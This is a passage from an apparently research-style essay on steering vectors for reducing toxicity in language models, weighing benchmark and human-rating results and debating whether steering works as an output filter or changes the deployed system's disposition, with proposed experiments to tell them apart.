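| Qwen-7B | 0.256 → 0.152 | 0.283 → 0.145 | 0.456 → 0.381 |

Scores fell by 18% to 49% on the two sets with subtler hostility and by 10% to 23% on the openly rude one. This suggests that steering does more than remove swear words, which alone would probably lower scores more on the openly rude set. The unsteered scores are well above zero, so using hostile input may be a practical way to avoid the floor effect in chat-tuned models.

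The researchers, however, made the vectors from one half of each dataset and tested them on the other half, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vector made from rude comments would reduce insinuation. *IF-GUIDE* also points out that Detoxify was trained mostly on explicit toxicity, so some of the apparent improvement could come from hostility that Detoxify no longer detects.

Human raters could settle whether the lower toxicity holds beyond the benchmark, but the human test was small. Two people who didn't know which method had produced each text rated 60 outputs from LLaMA-3-8B. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 without steering and 0.184 with it. If each method had 60 outputs, the difference amounts to about three texts and could easily be due to chance. The texts also came from all three datasets, and Wang and colleagues report only the combined result.

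ToxiGen statements may also be easier to recognise as toxic than what a capable model would write. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, classifiers readily detected a demeaning ToxiGen statement about how women dress, but often missed replies that GPT-3.5 had written to be implicitly toxic. In a stronger test, people would read the steered model's outputs that contain no listed swear words and pass the classifier, and judge how many are still hostile in context. Doing the same for an unsteered model would show whether steering had removed insinuation or replaced open abuse with it.

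### Filter or disposition

These results bear on a disagreement about what a lower toxicity score means. On one view, steering is an external filter. On this view, because the weights don't change, a steered base model is as disposed to write abuse as it was before, and will do so again once the vector is removed.

The other reading treats the weights and the steering vector as one system if a developer deploys them together, because users only interact with the combination. The system's disposition is how it behaves across the circumstances it may encounter. On this reading, steering can make the system less disposed to toxicity even though the same weights could produce more toxic text without the vector, just as a speed limiter makes a car slower without changing its engine.

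Toxicity returns when the vector is removed, but this supports the filter reading less than it seems to. A developer can store a fixed vector in the weights, and someone who received only those weights would have an ordinary model that wrote less toxic text. Chat tuning is also reversible, since fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless examples undid most of the tuning's effect on toxicity. If reversibility means that a disposition hasn't changed, then chat tuning hasn't changed the dispositions of many models either. In practice, though, removing a separate vector takes no training, and anyone can do it to an open model.

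Steering changes the computation that produces the text, whereas a filter usually reads finished text and blocks some of it. Later layers respond to the change and may even counteract it, as when Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself to return to the topic while a vector was pushing it off topic. If models often returned to abusive text in this way while being steered against toxicity, that would strongly support the interpretation of steering as a filter, but nobody has reported this.

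The second reading seems to me to describe a deployed system better, but it is easy to overstate. A disposition covers many circumstances, and a vector that works on web fragments but fails on requests for abuse has changed only a narrow disposition. On the Olmo-1B models, adversarial prompts still worked in more than a third of cases even with strong steering. If steering shifts the output the wrong way on a third of prompts, as it did for other traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the combined system may be less toxic on average but more toxic towards some users.

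### Results that would separate the two readings

Switching the vector off can't distinguish between the two readings, because both predict that the original behaviour returns. It can show why the effect lasts through a conversation. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), a study of empathy and negotiation, compares dialogues with steering at both of two turns, at neither, at only the first or at only the second. A toxicity study could steer only the first turn, then give the same transcript to a model that was never steered. If the two models were equally toxic from then on, the lasting effect would come only from the polite text already in the transcript.

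Wang and colleagues tested a related case by fine-tuning the heads they had selected. LLaMA-3-8B's ToxiGen score then fell from 0.250 to 0.220 without steering, and they conclude that the model had become inherently safer. The fall is smaller than the original score's spread of 0.034, so it could be noise. Their training objective also makes the selected heads better indicators of toxicity, which isn't obviously the same as making the model less likely to write toxic text.

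A more decisive experiment would compare a steered base model with the same model behind a real filter, which discards any continuation a classifier flags and samples another. Researchers would set both systems to the same toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, then have human raters judge their output on insinuation, hostile personas, other languages and long arguments. It would be misleading to call steering a filter if it did much better than the real one on these tests. If it did no better, there would be little reason to credit it with a broader change.

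Another test is whether steering changes the model's choices as well as its wording. Researchers could ask a steered chat-tuned model which of two replies to send to an annoying customer, or whether to forward a cruel joke, and have it answer with a single letter. If steering only stopped the model from producing abusive words, the model should choose the cruel option as often as before. The agree-or-disagree questions in *SteeringSafety* come close to this, but they test what the model endorses rather than what it would do.

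Further training would test how durable the reduction in toxicity is. Researchers could fine-tune a steered base model on harmless data with the steering vector on throughout, and do the same with its chat-tuned version. If the steered model stayed less toxic for at least as long as the chat-tuned one, it would be hard to argue that chat tuning changes a model's disposition while steering only filters its output.
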